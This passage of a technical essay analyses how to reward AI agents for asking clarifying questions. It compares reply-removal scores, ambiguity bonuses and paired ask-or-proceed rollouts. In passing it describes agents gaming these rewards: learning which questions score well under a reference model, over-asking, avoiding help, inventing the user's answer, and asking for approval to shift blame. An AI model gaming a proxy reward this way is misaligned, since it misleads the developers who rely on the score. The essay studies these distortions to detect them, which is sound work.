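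That experiment also included a version without the subtraction that makes the test counterfactual. In that version, success fell to 12.8% and the model asked 2.4 times per task instead of 1.3. This result is hard to explain because all candidate questions in a training group start from the same conversation, so they share the same prediction without the reply. Subtracting that prediction shifts every reward by the same amount, and the group average then cancels the shift. The subtraction should therefore have made no difference, unless the training code treated the choice not to ask differently in the two versions. The test used only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, so chance may explain part of the drop in success.

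The score also depends on what the model has to predict. This second method scores replies by the probability the model assigns to a written description of the user's whole goal, so a reply that reveals an irrelevant preference can still earn credit. CIGAsk scores only the final answer, and would give no credit for the K-option preference in Huang and colleagues' example.

### Large swings and small chances

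CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2.0 and then multiplies it by 0.3, so a question can earn at most 0.6 and lose at most 0.15. This seems to favour noisy questions. Suppose a reply is equally likely to raise or lower the log-probability of the right answer by 2. The average gain is zero before clipping but 0.75 after it, which is higher than the gain from a question that always gains 0.5.

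Normalization removes most of this advantage. CIGAsk normalizes each question's credit against that of the other questions in its group. In a group with two of these noisy questions and two dependable ones, the noisy ones have an average normalized score of about −0.09 without clipping and +0.07 with it. In a group with one noisy question and three dependable ones, the noisy question averages zero either way. Clipping therefore favours noisy questions only slightly. The paper's experiments don't vary the clipping limits, so the effect in practice is unknown.

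A larger problem is that the formula measures a ratio. A reply that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.001 to 0.0074 earns the maximum reward of 0.6, although the agent will almost certainly still be wrong. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 may well change the agent's answer but earns only 0.12.

Because of the normalization, the reply-removal score also can't teach an agent how often to ask. If a group contains a single question, that question's credit equals the group average, so its normalized score is zero. The score only ranks questions against each other, so CIGAsk needs another reward to teach the agent whether to ask.

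### The ambiguity bonus

That reward depends on labels that say whether each query is ambiguous. The agent earns +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and −0.3 for failing to. It earns −0.3 for asking about a clear query and nothing for answering one directly. Let q be the chance that a query is ambiguous. Asking earns 0.3(2q − 1) on average and answering directly earns −0.3q, so asking pays when

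q > 1/3

The agent should therefore ask even about a query that is nearly twice as likely to be clear as ambiguous. Changing the size of the bonus doesn't change this threshold, because all the terms scale with it. *PACT* has the same threshold when its penalty for asking is zero.

Adding the outcome reward lowers the line. If a reply improves the answer to an ambiguous query by g, and does nothing for a clear one, asking pays when

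q > 0.3/(0.9 + g)

If a question imposes a burden of 0.05, asking is worthwhile when q exceeds 0.05/g. At g = 0.1, the correct threshold is 0.50 but the reward's is 0.30, so the agent asks too much. At g = 0.3, the correct threshold is 0.17 but the reward's is 0.25, so the agent asks too little. The two thresholds match only at g = 0.18. A bonus that ignores how much the reply helps can therefore make the same agent ask too much when g is low and too little when g is high.

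Removing each reward in turn gave these results on PACIFIC:

| Rewards added to the outcome reward | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Reply-removal score only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

About 16% of the queries are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the queries that the agent with both rewards asked about were clear. This agent still did better overall than the version with neither reward. It asked a question on about 31 more queries in every 100, which lowers the average result by 0.016 at a burden of 0.05, but its F1 was 0.112 higher.

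The over-asking may also be specific to the model. After training with the same method, Gemma 2 9B asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results are suspiciously sensitive to the size of the bonus. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 cut F1 to about 0.70, close to the score with neither reward.

Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In some failures, the model wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it, without waiting for the user. In others, it restated the query as a statement. A simple count of questions would include both kinds of failure. The reply-removal score correctly gives an invented answer no credit, because that answer stays in both versions of the conversation. But the agent may still act on it as though the user had said it.

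A simulated user that answers inaccurately can also distort the score. When the user meant the first to second quarter, a 3-billion-parameter simulator answered "Which period?" with "Fiscal Year 2019". Its answers were consistent with the user's intent in only one of the eight cases the researchers checked by hand, while those of a 7-billion-parameter simulator were consistent in all eight. The agent trained with the smaller simulator reached an F1 of 0.677, compared with 0.783 for the agent trained with the larger one.

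### Going back to before the question

The ask-or-proceed test measures success directly. Huang and colleagues call the result the *residual query value*. For a given point in a conversation, it is

average result if the agent asks this question − average result if it proceeds

The same agent completes the task in both cases. It can still ask its own questions after proceeding, so the result measures what this question adds to what the agent would have done anyway.

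In CLEAT, a separate model that doesn't change during training lists up to six pieces of information that the agent could ask for. At each chosen point, the method runs five rollouts to the end of the task, all with the same conversation so far and the same hidden goal. Two proceed, two ask the question that currently looks most valuable, and one asks another question from the list. This last rollout provides evidence about questions whose current value estimates may be too low.

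The results train both the agent and a small network called the controller. The controller learns to predict the residual query value from the conversation, and the agent learns from each rollout's result minus the average result of proceeding. CLEAT doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a question that carries a 0.1 penalty and changes nothing loses only 0.1, rather than as much as an outright failure.

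The forced questions also help when an agent has stopped asking, because its GRPO groups would otherwise rarely contain a question. CLEAT's groups contain one whenever the task allows a question and the list isn't empty.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7, against 42.3 for GRPO and 50.5 for the best alternative, although on a telecoms benchmark it beat GRPO by less than a point. Part of the gain could come from the list of questions, so Huang and colleagues gave GRPO the same list and the same number of rollouts:

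| Method | Travel planning | Judging whether a request is vague | Correcting false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the list | 44.8 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
| CLEAT without the controller's guidance in choosing questions to test | 56.2 | 79.0 | 57.3 |
| CLEAT | 63.7 | 84.0 | 61.3 |

The method in the middle row keeps the paired rollouts and the controller but doesn't favour promising questions. It beats GRPO clearly in two columns and trails it slightly in the third, so the paired comparison seems to help, though not everywhere.

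To test whether a question's value changes as the agent learns, Huang and colleagues froze the controller for the rest of training, and scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings. They also tried choosing which questions to test by estimated information instead of estimated value. On airline tasks, the agent scored 35.0 when guided by value, 26.7 with no guidance and 23.3 when guided by information. Information may have scored lowest because informative questions use up turns that the agent needs for the task.

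CLEAT counts the burden on the user only if the benchmark sets a penalty for asking. Otherwise, its controller asks whenever the predicted gain is above zero, which leads it to ask too often, for the same reason a plain outcome reward does. Choosing the best of six candidates makes this worse. If none of the six has any value, and the prediction errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, at least one candidate will have a predicted gain above zero 98% of the time. Raising the threshold to k = 0.05 cuts this to 65% if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The threshold should therefore include both the user's burden and a margin for error.

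Khebour and Krishnaswamy used a simpler version of paired branches. At every turn of 150 training episodes in their shopping game, they copied the game and had the agent answer at once in one copy and ask a question before answering in the other. Both copies used the same random seeds to reduce chance differences between them. They used the results to start training a small component that chooses between asking and answering, while the model that writes the questions stayed frozen. After reinforcement learning on complete episodes, all five runs ended with an average reward of about 0.94. By contrast, one of the five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions partway through training and ended at 0.88.

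### How many rollouts a comparison needs

If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and the agent succeeds about half the time, each result has a variance of about 0.25. With n rollouts that ask and n that proceed, the standard error of the measured gain is √(0.5/n):

| Rollouts on each side | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 |

A gain of 0.1 can be distinguished from chance only when it is about twice the standard error, which requires 200 rollouts on each side. Even then, the test would detect it only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires just under 400 on each side, as in the trial with real users described earlier.

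Comparing a few rollouts with and without a question can't reliably show whether that question helped. Suppose asking raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, and a developer runs two rollouts with the question and two without, as CLEAT does for its favoured question. The measured gain will be positive 39% of the time, zero 37% of the time and negative 24% of the time.

Averaging over many comparisons reduces the noise. CLEAT compares questions at 16 points in each training step, over up to 120 steps. The standard error of the average gain is about 0.13 for one step and about 0.01 for all 1,920 comparisons. The controller can also learn patterns from many noisy comparisons, for instance that asking for a travel date usually helps and asking about airlines usually doesn't.

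Good pairing reduces the number of rollouts needed. If an average success rate of one half comes from a mix of tasks that the agent nearly always fails and tasks that it nearly always passes, comparing the same tasks on both sides removes much of the noise. With equal numbers of tasks at success rates of 0.1 and 0.9, about 72 rollouts on each side would detect the same gain. Shared random seeds could in principle cut this to 36 if asking changed the result only where it helped, but in practice the two conversations diverge as soon as one contains a question. Large gains also need fewer rollouts. In the shopping game, a question that separates two items raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, and four rollouts on each side are enough.

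During training, a developer could collect 200 points where the agent asked a question and replay each one with the question and with the question blocked. The block would need to cover later turns, because otherwise the agent may ask the same thing on its next turn and a useful question would seem to add nothing. This takes 400 rollouts per checkpoint for one average. Separate averages for first, second and later questions need 200 points each, but a single average can hide differences between questions. If half the questions gain 0.25 and the other half gain nothing, the average gain of 0.125 exceeds a burden of 0.05, so all of them would seem worth asking.

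### Which distortions each test exposes

| Distortion | Removing the reply | Proceeding without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a complete request | Gain near zero | Same success either way, so the burden is wasted |
| Vague opener | Gain near zero, unless the simulated user volunteers everything | Little gain, with the same exception |
| Answer already in the conversation | Gain near zero, because the reference model can read it there | Little gain |
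| Answer in a file the agent hasn't opened | High gain, so the test misses it | Little gain, if the agent then opens the file |
| Question that ends a hard task | Nothing to score, because no reply comes | Proceeding sometimes succeeds and asking never does |
| Request for approval that shifts the blame | Gain near zero, because "go ahead" doesn't reveal the answer | No gain, if the grader uses a fixed goal |
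| Help avoidance | Nothing to score, because the agent didn't ask | Positive gain from the question it should have asked |

The tests differ most in the last row. Reply removal only works on questions that the agent asked, so it can't be used on an agent that has stopped asking. To find missed questions, a developer has to insert them, which requires a list of what the agent could have asked. A model generates CLEAT's list, so any detail the model overlooks goes untested. For files that the agent hasn't opened, the planted-answer test takes less work, because the developer already knows where the answer is.

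Reply removal needs only two predictions from a fixed reference model, so a developer can score every question in training, but the score is only a proxy for success. The ask-or-proceed test measures success directly, but it requires many complete rollouts and a task that the developer can restart from the middle with the same hidden goal. A developer can use the reply-removal score throughout training and check it against paired rollouts at each checkpoint. If the score keeps rising while the measured gain stays flat, the agent has probably learned which questions score well under the reference model.

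### Value that neither test counts

Counterfactual tests can miss the value of questions that prevent rare disasters. Suppose a completed task is worth 1 and a question has a burden of 0.05. If one database clean-up in 500 would destroy records that the user needs, with a harm of 100, a question that always prevents this has an average benefit of 0.2, four times its burden. But 200 rollouts that proceed without asking have a 67% chance of containing no disaster, and the measured benefit is then zero. Reply removal has the same problem, because the reply in the other 499 cases is "yes, go ahead", which adds nothing to the prediction. A developer can test dangerous cases separately and multiply the benefit by how often they occur, but this works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the task's score counts the damage.

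Both tests also omit a question's effect on the user's trust, because they stop at the end of the task. Suppose a question gains 0.06 at a burden of 0.05, for a net value of 0.01. If it lowers the chance that the user answers a later question worth 0.40 by 5 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.02, and the first question wasn't worth asking. The tests can also undervalue a question. A traveller who confirms the dates of an expensive booking may feel safer leaving the rest to the agent, even if the agent already had the dates right. Simulated users mostly don't lose patience or gain confidence, so longer rollouts with the same simulators wouldn't reveal either effect.

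Other questions are useful only in combination. Suppose an agent has to book a meeting room and has a 1 in 20 chance of guessing the date correctly and the same chance of guessing the room size. Without asking, it succeeds 0.25% of the time. With one answer it succeeds 5% of the time, a gain of 0.0475, which is slightly less than a burden of 0.05 for asking. With both answers it always succeeds, and the gain is about 0.90 after subtracting both burdens. A test that allows only one question before the agent must answer, like the initial comparison in the shopping game, would reject the first question. CLEAT's rollouts continue to the end of the task, so they would capture its value, provided the agent goes on to ask the second.

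The answer to a question can also help in later tasks. Asking whether a traveller always prefers an aisle seat may add 0.03 to today's booking, less than the burden of 0.05. If the agent remembers the answer for ten bookings, the total gain is 0.30. A test that ends with the first booking scores the question at −0.02, and an agent trained on that score would learn to guess the seat every time. To measure the full value, the rollouts would have to cover all ten bookings and the agent's memory between them.
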